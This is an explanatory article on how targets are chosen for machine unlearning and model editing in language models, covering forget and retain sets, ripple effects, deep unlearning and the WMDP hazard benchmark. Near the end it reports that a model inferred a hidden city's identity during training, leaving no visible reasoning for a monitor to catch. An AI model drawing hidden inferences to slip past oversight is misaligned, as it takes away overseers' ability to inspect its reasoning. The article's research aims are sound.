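# Choosing what to remove from an AI model in unlearning and editing

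## What has to be decided before knowledge is removed from a model?

Machine unlearning changes a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from the start. Model editing is a related practice that replaces or deletes a single stated fact by changing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers apply both mainly to large language models, which absorb facts, song lyrics and skills as they learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. The weights are not labelled with what they store, so anyone who wants to remove something must first specify it in a form that a training program can use.

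The target is the text, fact, concept or capability that someone wants to remove from a model. Most research on unlearning starts after the target has been chosen, but choosing it is also hard. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of methods, lists "defining what knowledge should be erased or preserved" among the field's persistent challenges.

### Why people want models to forget

Privacy was the first motivation for unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to demand that companies delete their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that machine-learning researchers often read this right as covering trained models as well as stored records, though that reading is open to debate. Destroying a whole model because one person objects would be extreme. Retraining it without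 that person's data is expensive, and thousands of people may ask. Unlearning began as a search for a cheaper alternative. Interest has grown quickly, and the same team counted 810 preprints on the subject up to early December 2024, 428 of them from that year.

Copyright holders mostly object to a model's outputs, but a 2026 ruling also covers what the model has memorised. The Munich regional court found for GEMA, a German collecting society, against the music generator Suno over six sample songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that memorisation in the model is itself a reproduction, and compared the model to a compressed music file. On that reasoning, a filter that blocks the songs from the output would still leave an infringing copy in the model.

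Safety is the newer motive for removing knowledge. Developers and governments fear that a model could help someone do serious harm. To measure whether dangerous knowledge has been removed, researchers often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for that knowledge.

Some requesters can identify what they want removed much more precisely than others. A person asking for erasure can often identify the records, while a songwriter can name a song but can rarely identify all the copies of it in the training data. A safety team may have little more than a description of what it fears.

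### Editing one fact

Model editing seems like the easy case, because the target can be stated in one line. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, describes a fact as a triplet of two entities and a relation, such as "Rome", "is located in", "Italy". The editor looks for a weight change that encodes the triplet without altering the model's other knowledge.

Even an edit to a single fact targets more than one line of text. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in a model. The editor also wants the new answer when the prompt contains "the landmark known as the Eiffel Tower".

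Editing replaces knowledge, while unlearning only removes it, so using editing for removal also requires deciding what the model should say instead. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) used three editing methods for removal and tried the word "dummy", a wrong answer, and a polite evasion as replacements. They tested these on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whose facts appear nowhere else. With "dummy" as the replacement, an editing method called ROME passed the test for forgetting, but the model scored 0.153 for general usefulness, against 0.614 for a reference model that had not been trained on the authors in question. When ROME replaced the same facts with wrong answers, the resulting model produced no output for many prompts.

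### The objective, and what it leaves out

Most unlearning methods that retrain the weights share one general form. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, write it like this:

```
minimise over θ:   E[x ∈ D_f] ℓ_adv(x; θ)   +   E[x ∈ D_r] ℓ_reg(x; θ)
```

θ stands for the model's weights, and "minimise over θ" means adjusting them to make the whole sum small. D_f is the forget set, the example texts of what to remove, and D_r is the retain set, the example texts of what to keep. x is one text from either set, and E is the average over that set. The forgetting loss, ℓ_adv, falls as the model gets worse at x. The keeping loss, ℓ_reg, falls as the model gets better at x or stays closer to the original model.

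Methods differ in the losses they use. Gradient ascent, the simplest, negates the ordinary prediction error on the forget set, so that training increases the error. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), published with WMDP, pushes the model's internal activity on forget texts towards a fixed random direction and holds its activity on retain texts to what it was before.

The formula has no symbol for the target itself, such as a song, a person or a hazard, only for the texts that someone chose to represent it. Zhu and colleagues write that the forget set "approximates" the domain to be removed. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does include a symbol for the target in its version of the forgetting loss, but its formula for gradient ascent replaces that symbol with an average over the forget set.

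Two companies could therefore receive the same request, run the same method and remove different things because they collected different texts. Even using the same texts doesn't guarantee the same result. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that, in editing, many candidate models fit the edit data equally well but disagree on harder questions the data doesn't cover. Which model the algorithm produces depends on its built-in tendencies, which researchers understand poorly.

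The retain set matters as much as the forget set. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, go further, saying that it "defines the effective forget set". They tested six models, each trained with a different unlearning method to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The word "Challenger" appeared in the forget set but not in the retain set. When asked which letter in that word is the first to appear twice, five of the six models gave wrong answers or gibberish. The word's spelling was not meant to be removed, but nothing in the retain set protected it.

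### From a request to a test

Suppose a rights holder asks a company to stop its model from reproducing "Never Gonna Give You Up". *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) uses this song to illustrate forget set curation, its term for turning a request into a forget set. The paper studies this process with CleanSlate, a benchmark of songs and books. The company has to make several decisions between receiving the request and finishing the model, and any one of them can go wrong even if the others are right.

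A company first has to decide what a removal request means, because if it guesses wrong, it will remove the wrong thing, however carefully it works. "Stop reproducing the song" might cover only the exact lyrics, or also close paraphrases, or even any mention of the song. Requests about people are even more ambiguous. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that "forget Stephen King" could refer to the facts of the novelist's life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

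The next decision is the scope, meaning everything that must change for the target to count as removed. The idea came from model editing, and *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) used it early in the work on language models. For the song, someone has to decide whether the scope includes a translation, or a chorus quoted in a review. Jha and colleagues define it narrowly, so that the exact wording should become hard to elicit while facts about the song stay. Copyright law would define it differently, since it permits some parody and criticism, and Bogen and colleagues say that none of the unlearning methods they describe can tell a permitted use from an infringing one.

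The next decision is which texts to include. A page with the full lyrics clearly belongs in the forget set, but Jha and colleagues also found the words in a Python file on GitHub, a newspaper report about a flash mob, and a restaurant review that works the chorus into a description of a sandwich. A forget set made only of lyrics pages misses these texts, while including them in full also marks their unrelated content for removal. The retain set matters too, because if it contains no other pop songs, nothing in the objective penalises losing them.

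The update also requires choices, including the method, the number of training steps and the balance between the two losses. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with a method called NPO in which raising the weight on the keeping loss, which protects other knowledge, at first improved both forgetting and general usefulness, but raising it further made forgetting worse.

Finally, someone tests the result. Jha and colleagues give the model 100 characters of a lyric and compute the probability it assigns to the exact next 100. They call a passage extractable if that probability is at least one in a thousand. They run the same measurement on works the removal request doesn't cover, and they ask the model questions about what happens in the songs and books to check whether the facts remain.

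A test that uses only direct questions can make removal look successful when the model still has the knowledge. Peleg and colleagues tested a small Llama model that had been treated with RMU to remove facts about the Challenger disaster. With direct questions, it revealed only 4% of the facts. The figure rose to 80% when they added questions that reach the same facts without naming the disaster, and to 100% when they reversed the questions, stating the fact and asking for the event.

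### Four kinds of target

How hard these decisions are depends heavily on what kind of thing the target is.

Training examples are the most concrete kind of target for removal. If a document in the training data contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", a search can find it. Bogen and colleagues, who give this example, call such material "observed information".

Even a single fact can be hard to isolate, because a model can contain a fact that no document states. Bogen and colleagues imagine one text saying that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday and another saying that Susan lives in Philadelphia. From these, the model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. Deleting either text might prevent the inference, but it might not if other texts support it.

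A concept has no obvious list of texts to remove. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) distinguishes the Harry Potter books, which could serve as a forget set, from the concept of Harry Potter, which also appears in reviews, fan fiction and ordinary conversation. Researchers tend to turn the problem of removing a concept into the easier one of removing specific texts. When a request names an entity, they usually build a set of text samples about it and remove those, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025).

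A capability is something the model can do, and it may not correspond to any particular training texts. Yoon and colleagues describe a hypothetical model trained on worked mathematical solutions that the developer had no right to use. The developer could make the model fail every question in that collection, but much of the collection's influence would remain if the model still solved other hard problems because of what it learned there. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude the most general capabilities from their definitions. They give the example of edge detection in images, which has no natural subset of the training data because almost any picture contributes to it.

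### Why the field could overlook the choice

Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015 for systems that could forget particular data along with whatever had been derived from it. The formal version that grew out of this starts with a training set D and a forget set S inside it. The ideal result is the model one would get by training from scratch on D without S. The requester supplies S, so what to remove and what would count as success are both decided before any work begins.

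Unlearning can succeed under the formal definition even if the model still gets the examples in S right, because a model retrained without S may learn the same pattern from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this by deleting two circles and a star from a training set of shapes. The retrained model still recognises the deleted circles, since many other circles remain in the training set, but it misses the star. This is the right outcome for a deletion request, but a failure for someone who wanted the model to stop recognising circles.

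Removing a concept from a model would require the set of all training examples that express it, which Triantafillou and colleagues write as S^full. In practice people have only some of those examples, and these can fit more than one concept. Two circles and a star, for instance, could be a sample of "circles and stars", of "shapes without right angles", or of something else. The problem is harder with today's language models because researchers seldom control the training data, and the texts they use to specify what the model should forget may never have been part of it.

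Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the deletion of given examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for concepts and behaviours. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "unlearning" for deletion and use other words for everything else. Both groups agree that researchers have been treating two problems as one. Most papers still use "unlearning" for both.

Even deleting training data has always required some choices. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a company to remove their photographs from the training data of an image generator. The company has to decide whether to also remove family photos with other people in them, and photos where the person is in the background.

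### Two ways to fail

Bogen and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to the fact that people usually care about a model's outputs, while removal in the strict sense acts on its training data. Their recurring example is Spiderman. A company could delete every copyrighted picture of him it can find, but that may not be enough. It could also delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form, which might well work but would also remove a great deal that nobody meant to lose. The researchers see no obvious or appropriate way to translate such an open-ended goal into something an algorithm can carry out.

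CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so it satisfies the strict sense of removal about as well as any unlearning method could. But the data did include people's holiday snapshots from places like Disney World, and when prompted for Mickey Mouse, the model produces something a court might well find too similar to the original.

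An *error of choice* occurs when someone names the wrong thing to remove, or too little or too much of the right thing. In an *error of removal*, someone names the right thing, but it stays in the model. Both errors can have the same visible result, a model that still does what it was supposed to stop doing. Telling them apart takes an experiment that holds one decision fixed and varies another.

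Jha and colleagues built forget sets for 50 works per model by searching a training corpus for text that overlapped with those works. On each of three models, they gave the same sets to three unlearning methods. On average, SimNPO cut the number of extractable passages by 10.5%, RMU by 32.8%, and UNDIAL by 98.2%. Someone who had run only SimNPO might have blamed the search for the weak result. But because all three methods received the same texts, most of the gap has to come from the methods, so SimNPO's result looks largely like a failure of removal, not of the search.

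UNDIAL's result is weaker than it first appears because the method also cut extractable passages from works outside the request by 83.5%. The forget sets may have contained text that many songs share, or the method may affect other works whatever text it is given. Replacing the search results with passages taken directly from the requested works left the damage to other works about the same, which suggests that the search is not the only cause. Jha and colleagues suspect that the works overlap in the training text that supports them.

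An error of removal is also easier to catch with a test than an error of choice. Questions drawn from the forget set will show whether the named material is still in the model, but they will usually miss an error of choice, because they omit whatever the forget set omits. According to Yoon and colleagues, recent evaluations most often measure success by whether the model fails to give the reference answer to a question about the deletion target. A developer who gets a bad score on such a test can reasonably try a stronger method, but if the target was wrong, a stronger method will improve the score while removing the wrong thing more thoroughly.

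## How far does a target extend beyond the facts it names?

A removal target can include other wordings of the same knowledge, which are easier to handle, as well as other facts that imply it.

### Texts that count as the same

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, define scope by sorting texts into groups. They begin with a narrower problem, "data unlearning", in which the model should give far less probability to texts like those in the forget set and at least as much as before to texts like those in the retain set. They think this is too narrow for most purposes, since someone who wants a piece of knowledge removed wants its rephrasings removed too. So they add a relation between texts:

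```
x ~_T x′                    x and x′ express the same unit of knowledge under task T
[x]_T = { x′ : x ~_T x′ }   the scope of x
```

For a removal task T, the equivalence class [x]_T is the set of all texts that count as the same as x. If x is to be forgotten, "scope unlearning" requires the model to give very little probability to every text in [x]_T, including those outside the forget set.

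If the task is to remove the family relation in "Ana is Ben's mother", the target also includes "Ben's mother is Ana" and a French translation. If the task is to remove exact wording, as with a song lyric, the target includes only the sentence and its near copies. A task aimed at abusive language would group texts by tone, so the target could include two insults about different people but not a polite version of either. Removing abusive language may also need a different method. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found that reusing an objective designed for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while an objective they designed for toxic language reduced it by 6–24%.

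Under the definition, scope depends on the task as well as the text, and a method fails if it suppresses the forget texts but not their rephrasings. Liao and colleagues show that existing methods remove too little or too much. A model treated with NPO lost the wording they tested but kept the knowledge behind it. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a keeping loss, also removed knowledge outside the scope.

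The definition leaves open how to decide whether two texts are equivalent. Whoever sets the task has to supply that criterion, and nobody can apply it by hand to a large forget set. Liao and colleagues use a reasoning model to write a line of reasoning and a suitable response for each forget text. They train the treated model on these, so in practice the boundary depends on what another language model wrote.

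The definition has two further gaps. A text that is outside the scope but unlike anything in the retain set falls under neither requirement, so a model can lose it and still satisfy the definition. The spelling of "Challenger", which Peleg and colleagues found damaged, was roughly such a case. The definition also compares texts two at a time, so it doesn't naturally cover a fact that two other texts imply only in combination.

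### How editing research tests the boundary

Researchers who edit models had to draw a similar line earlier, for facts they wanted to replace. A widely used dataset for this is CounterFact, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced the editing method ROME. Each entry asks for a false statement, such as one that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and the tests then check whether

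- the model gives the new answer to the original prompt (efficacy),
- it gives the new answer when the prompt has different wording (paraphrase, or generalisation),
- its answers about other subjects stay as they were (specificity).

The dataset's specificity check uses questions about subjects that resemble the edited one, because an edit is more likely to affect those by mistake. For example, after an edit that changes one person's native language to English, the model might be asked for Montesquieu's native language, and it should still answer French. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made this check harder with CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement before each of these questions. This is more likely to expose an edit that has simply made the model give the new answer too readily.

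These checks cover unrelated facts and rewordings of the edited fact, but they reveal little about related facts that should change with it. For example, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome hasn't incorporated the edit if it still places the museum in France rather than Italy.

### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) test that middle ground in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They define an edit's ripple effect as the further facts that the model must add, change or delete because of the edit, and its severity as the number of those facts. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit, because the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city would also have to change. Giving the musician Prince an extra sibling is much less severe.

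Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six tests. The table shows them for an edit that makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Test | Example question | Should the edit change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
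| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database. For each of 54 relations, the team listed by hand the other relations that depend on it and wrote rules for working out the new answers. For "mother", the dependent relations include sibling, aunt and uncle. The scope of an edit in this benchmark is therefore everything those rules reach within two steps of the edited fact. The edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 questions on average.

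The team applied three editing methods to language models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They counted only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew. Even so, average accuracy was only 38–66%. Models scored at least 86.8% in every setting when a question used another name for the same subject, but they did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit. With ROME on the GPT-J model, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have many related facts to update.

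In a sample of ROME's failures, the edited model gave the original answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave another wrong answer. Putting the new fact in the prompt ("Imagine that...") without changing the weights worked better than ROME, by an average of 29 points on one LLaMA model. This suggests that the model could often infer a fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but was less able to do so when the fact was edited into its weights.

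Results since then have been mixed, and part of the apparent success in the original benchmark comes from copying. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) found that for 31.9% of their test questions about an edit's consequences, the answer appears word for word in the edit itself. After ordinary further training on the edited fact, a small Llama model scored 76.0% on these questions but only 7.8% on the others, less than the 9.2% it scored with no edit. The best earlier editing method reached 12.7% on those harder questions, and their own method reached 22.4%. These scores are low partly because the team kept questions about obscure people whom the model knew nothing about.

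PropMEND improves results by training a second network on thousands of edits and questions about their consequences, so someone has to supply examples of what should follow from an edit. On a new dataset built around well-known entities, it scored 64.0% when the relations and entities had appeared in that training, and 17.7% in the hardest case, when neither had.

*ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalisation as the hardest category, but *SUIT* (2025) reports lower scores on one kind of composition. On 100 edits about popular subjects, three methods scored between 0.19 and 0.26 out of 1 for logical generalisation and zero on the second compositionality test, which identifies Prince through his record label.

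A method that spreads an edit to more related facts can also alter facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both effects for five methods on GPT-J. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit beat ROME on the first measure (66.8% against 60.5%) but did worse on the second (71.2% against 65.9%). A method called GLAME did best on both, so updating more of the right facts doesn't have to mean disturbing more of the others. The team found more damage where the facts to be kept sit close together in the model's internal representation. They argue that an editor should plan the two sets of facts jointly. Their own method does this and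 declines edits that look too risky, but it still needs a list of which neighbours to change and which to keep.

### Can anyone write the full list of consequences?

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland, and they say it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that the difficulty is deeper because editing is a case of belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their mind. Philosophers have no agreed solution to it. The paper describes twelve open problems, several of which directly concern scope.

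One problem is that a new fact can fit several possible worlds. Suppose an editor tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and the edit doesn't determine which. An evaluator who asks the model for Obama's nationality therefore has no correct answer to grade against. Ordinary edits have the same problem. An edit saying that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't determine where they live instead.

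The right consequences of an edit also depend on what the model already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Carl Hempel's puzzle about whether all ravens are black. If you have seen every object in the world but one, and every raven so far was black, then learning that the last object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black, but if billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple is almost no evidence. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. The researchers knew of no editing work that had checked a model's background beliefs before scoring its answers.

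Many consequences of a fact are only probable. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, that should change how likely we think it is to be venomous, but even experts may disagree about how much. A list of facts inside and outside the scope can't record such partial changes. Hase and colleagues also doubt whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise. It may imitate the beliefs of different authors in different contexts. If so, when an edit works in one context and fails in another, the editing method isn't necessarily at fault.

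Because these answers were missing, they generated a corpus for which they could compute them. It consists of sentences about 100,000 facts, in which some properties make others more likely. For example, having studied at a certain architecture school makes a person more likely to be an architect. They trained an 83-million-weight language model on the corpus. They also fitted a statistical model to the same data, so that they could calculate the exact probability of each related fact after any edit.

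The edits worked every time. But when an edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the language model's accuracy on that question fell from 97% to 1%. For example, after an edit changed which university someone had attended, the model still gave their old occupation. Answers about other people barely changed. These edits would have scored very well on the usual tests of efficacy and specificity.

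This result comes from one editing method on a very small model, and Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better. Larger models have shown the same weakness in ripple tests, though they have seldom failed so completely.

Their point about possible worlds matters even more for removal than for replacement. They observe that "it is not the case that X", where X was true, is often consistent with many possible worlds. Deleting a fact only requires the model to stop supporting it, not to deny it, and there may be several ways to do that.

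### When the remaining facts imply the deleted one

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) explains that editing means changing a premise and working forward to its consequences, while removing a fact requires working backward to the premises that would let the model reconstruct it.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines deep unlearning in terms of deductive closure. The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything you can reach from them by repeatedly applying a given set of rules until nothing new appears. A model has "deeply unlearned" a fact only if the fact lies outside the closure of the facts the model retains. The researchers call deleting only the fact itself "superficial unlearning".

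Consider an invented family:

```
Fact 1:    Ana is Ben's mother.
Fact 2:    Ben and Carla are full siblings.
Rule:      If A is B's mother, and B and C are full siblings, then A is C's mother.
Follows:   Ana is Carla's mother.
```

Suppose someone asks a company to remove "Ana is Carla's mother". If the company deletes only that sentence, the model can still infer it from the two facts and the rule. The company also has to delete either Fact 1 or Fact 2. Deleting one is enough, so there are two smallest forget sets, and the request gives no reason to prefer one. If the company deletes Fact 1, the model loses the identity of Ben's mother. If it deletes Fact 2, the model loses the identity of his sister. Either way, the model loses information about Ben, who may not have asked for any deletion.

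A larger family gives the company more choices. Say the model also knows that Ana is Ed's mother, and that Ed and Carla are full siblings. The model can now infer the deleted fact by two routes, and the company has to delete one fact from each route, which it can do in four ways. But if the model has also stored that Ben and Ed are full siblings, a fact that mentions neither Ana nor Carla, two of those four ways no longer work. For instance, deleting "Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ed and Carla are full siblings" still leaves a path from Ana to Ed to Ben to Carla.

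Belief revision theory offers a rule of thumb for choosing between premises. According to a summary that Hase and colleagues quote, a person facing a contradiction should give up the beliefs with "as little explanatory power and overall informational value as possible". By this rule, the company might keep Fact 2 if much of the model's other knowledge about the family depends on it. But the rule doesn't consider whose privacy matters more, and a lawyer might reasonably choose to remove Fact 2 instead. With dual-use knowledge, which serves both harmful and beneficial work, people may need every premise.

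The researchers tested deep unlearning on a synthetic dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts (birth years, birthplaces and jobs), with 48 deduction rules. They trained four language models on the data and tried to remove 55 facts from each model, one at a time, with four unlearning methods.

The researchers scored the results on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of facts in a smallest sufficient deletion set that the model has lost. Several such sets may exist, so they use the one the method comes closest to deleting in full, which they find approximately. Accuracy is the share of the remaining facts that the model still gets right. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

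No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any of the models. The best result was for gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, where accuracy was 0.77 once recall had reached 0.8. Losing nearly a quarter of everything else is a lot of damage for removing one fact. Yet gradient ascent could remove only the named fact without much damage, so it would have passed a test limited to that fact. The difference is less surprising given that deep unlearning of a single fact in this dataset can mean deleting more than ten others.

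Unlearning did the most damage to facts close to the target. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, the models kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

These results reflect the task as well as the methods. The methods received only the fact to be removed, with no indication of which premises should go, so any premise they deleted was a side effect. In the terms used earlier, the task had an error of choice built into it. The experiment shows that naming the conclusion isn't enough, but it doesn't show how well the same methods would do with a carefully chosen set of premises.

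The researchers have since added real-world facts from MQuAKE, an existing dataset with one-step deductions, and they still find that methods either leave the target deducible or remove too much unrelated knowledge.

Newer benchmarks extend the idea to less neatly structured knowledge. For each deleted fact, *GONE* (2026) includes chains of two or three steps that lead back to it. It checks what the model keeps by testing facts that share no relations with the deleted one. Judging by the family experiment, those are probably the easiest facts to keep, so good scores on them wouldn't rule out damage to more closely related facts.

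Strict rules also miss facts that are merely likely. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) represents the knowledge around a target as a network of facts, each with a confidence score, and uses a strong language model to judge whether the target can still be inferred from them. This is closer to how people would guess a missing fact, and the paper finds that supposedly forgotten facts can persist through related ones. But the scope then depends on the judge, because a stronger model can infer more from the same facts. A deletion that passes with one judge may therefore fail with another.

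### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

In the family example, the target fact follows from at least one short list of premises. A model can also learn something that cannot be inferred from any small group of facts.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) examines what happens when developers remove a fact from the training data but leave indirect evidence of it across many documents. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no training text named the hidden city or its country. When asked what City 50337 was, the model answered correctly (Paris, for example) 56% of the time on average across five hidden cities. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to pick a common food of the hidden place from a list that included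 foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one an average probability of 57%.

The model did this without writing out any reasoning, and it did much worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt. They conclude that it probably worked out the city during training, so a monitor would have no visible reasoning step to detect. In another task, models trained on individual flips of a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave consistently different answers from models trained on a 70% coin. Telling the two coins apart at 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a handful of examples could not have produced the difference.

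The ability was unreliable in 2024. Models failed on more complicated patterns. The training sets were also built only to teach the hidden facts, whereas real hints would be buried among irrelevant documents. The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to manage it in cases that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, and both models are now old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports a related ability, in which models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they see later. It groups the hidden-city result with a 2025 finding that models can describe a behaviour they have been trained to display.

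A forget set is harder to choose for the hidden city, City 50337, than for Ana's family. Three exact distances are normally enough to locate a point on the globe, so the forget set would have to include nearly all of the thousands in the training data. The alternative is to delete the locations of the other cities from the model, which would hide City 50337 but also remove most of the model's knowledge of geography.

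## How do experts decide which knowledge counts as hazardous?

In the cases of Ana's family and the hidden city, someone could state the fact they wanted removed. A safety team that fears a model will help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack often can't state exactly what to remove. That help could draw on thousands of facts, most of which have ordinary uses, so someone has to decide which ones count as hazardous.

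Unlearning researchers have mostly relied on one group's answer, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. AI developers already had their own tests, but these were private, so outside researchers couldn't use them to study removal. The tests also covered only a few specific routes to harm, so a low score didn't show that a model was safe in general.

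### Starting from threat models

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and what knowledge each step requires. The WMDP experts first wrote threat models for each field, then wrote questions that an attacker might face while carrying out the steps. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

The steps in the biology risk chain are ideation, design, build, test, learn and release. The middle four steps form a loop, since each round of results can lead to a new design. The 1,273 biology questions fall under six headings: "Dual-use Virology", "Bioweapons & Bioterrorism", "Reverse Genetics & Easy Editing", "Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens", "Viral Vector Research" and "Expanding Access". Most of these are areas of research, not steps in the chain, so the number of questions under each doesn't show how thoroughly the experts covered any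 one step.

In cybersecurity, the headings follow the stages of an attack: reconnaissance, weaponisation, exploitation and post-exploitation. The experts wrote 1,242 of the 1,987 questions on weaponisation, which here includes finding vulnerabilities, and only 20 on reconnaissance. Li and colleagues focused on weaponisation on purpose, because they considered it the most difficult stage in many attacks and one where language models might help a lot. A model's score is the share of questions it gets right, so its score would hardly change if it lost everything it knew about reconnaissance.

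The chemistry set has 408 questions, nearly a third of them under "General Knowledge". Li and colleagues used this set only for measurement and didn't try to remove the chemistry knowledge from any model, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. So experts could consider knowledge hazardous enough to measure without concluding that they should remove it.

### Three levels of hazard

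Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The lowest is basic knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. The highest is information so directly useful to an attacker that nobody should publish it. WMDP tests the middle level, which is specialist knowledge that the experts believe is closely tied to the highest level. The researchers aim to remove the highest level by removing the middle one.

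For biology, the team looked for knowledge that a model shouldn't hand out but that would add little risk if it appeared in a public dataset, two requirements that are in tension. The experts drew many of the questions from open-access papers, and Li and colleagues say that a low-skilled person could find some of the material with routine online searches. The argument for removing this knowledge therefore depends less on how dangerous it is on its own than on its connection to the level above.

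When the team asked experts to flag questions that were too sensitive, each expert used their own view of the risks. There is no formula for assigning a fact to a hazard level.

### Precursors, neighbours and components

Li and colleagues couldn't publish the most dangerous knowledge, so they needed questions that could stand in for it. These questions can test a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the knowledge they want to remove.

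Suppose a publisher wants to remove the solution to a detective novel from a model. Outsiders should be able to check that the solution is gone, using a test that doesn't reveal it. A precursor question would be about an earlier discovery that leads the detective to the culprit. A neighbour question would be about something else in the final chapter. A component question would be about one piece of the solution, such as who had a key to the library.

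Precursor questions are based on the assumption that a model without the earlier knowledge won't have the later knowledge either. Li and colleagues expect that unlearning one line of research will also remove "a large subset" of what builds on it. People often learn in that order, but a language model doesn't have to. If its training data states a later result, the model could learn that result without learning the earlier work behind it.

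For chemistry topics where some questions are harmless and others very dangerous, the experts wrote neighbour questions close to the boundary between the two. They assumed that a model's knowledge just inside the boundary correlates with its knowledge just outside it. In the editing experiment by Hase and colleagues, edits almost never carried over to related answers, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption, though removal may behave differently. A method could still erase the material near the boundary, score perfectly on the neighbour questions, and leave the most dangerous material in the model.

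The reasoning behind component questions is that an attacker needs every part, so removing some of them makes the whole harder to put together. This fails if the attacker can get the missing part elsewhere or use another part in its place. Many components also have legitimate uses, so the team chose ones used mainly for attacks.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score might still be unable to combine what it knows into a plan. The claim about low scores depends on how well the public questions stand in for the hazardous knowledge. The team ran one check of this, testing a small model on 122 biology questions it had withheld as too sensitive. The model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. But both sets of questions came from the same process,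 so the check can't reveal a danger that nobody involved had thought of.

### What the WMDP team left out

Li and colleagues mostly excluded defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, from the material to be removed, because removing it would hinder the people who prevent harm. Defensive knowledge is easier to separate out in biology than in cybersecurity. They think a model could lose the history of biological weapons programmes without much harm to work on countermeasures, but they say that most cybersecurity knowledge is useful to both attackers and defenders. For such cases, they suggest that developers give ordinary users the unlearned model and let approved professionals use the original.

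The team also removed sensitive material, dropping any question that an expert flagged. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed each question in those fields. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the dataset against US export-control rules, which restrict the release of certain technical information.

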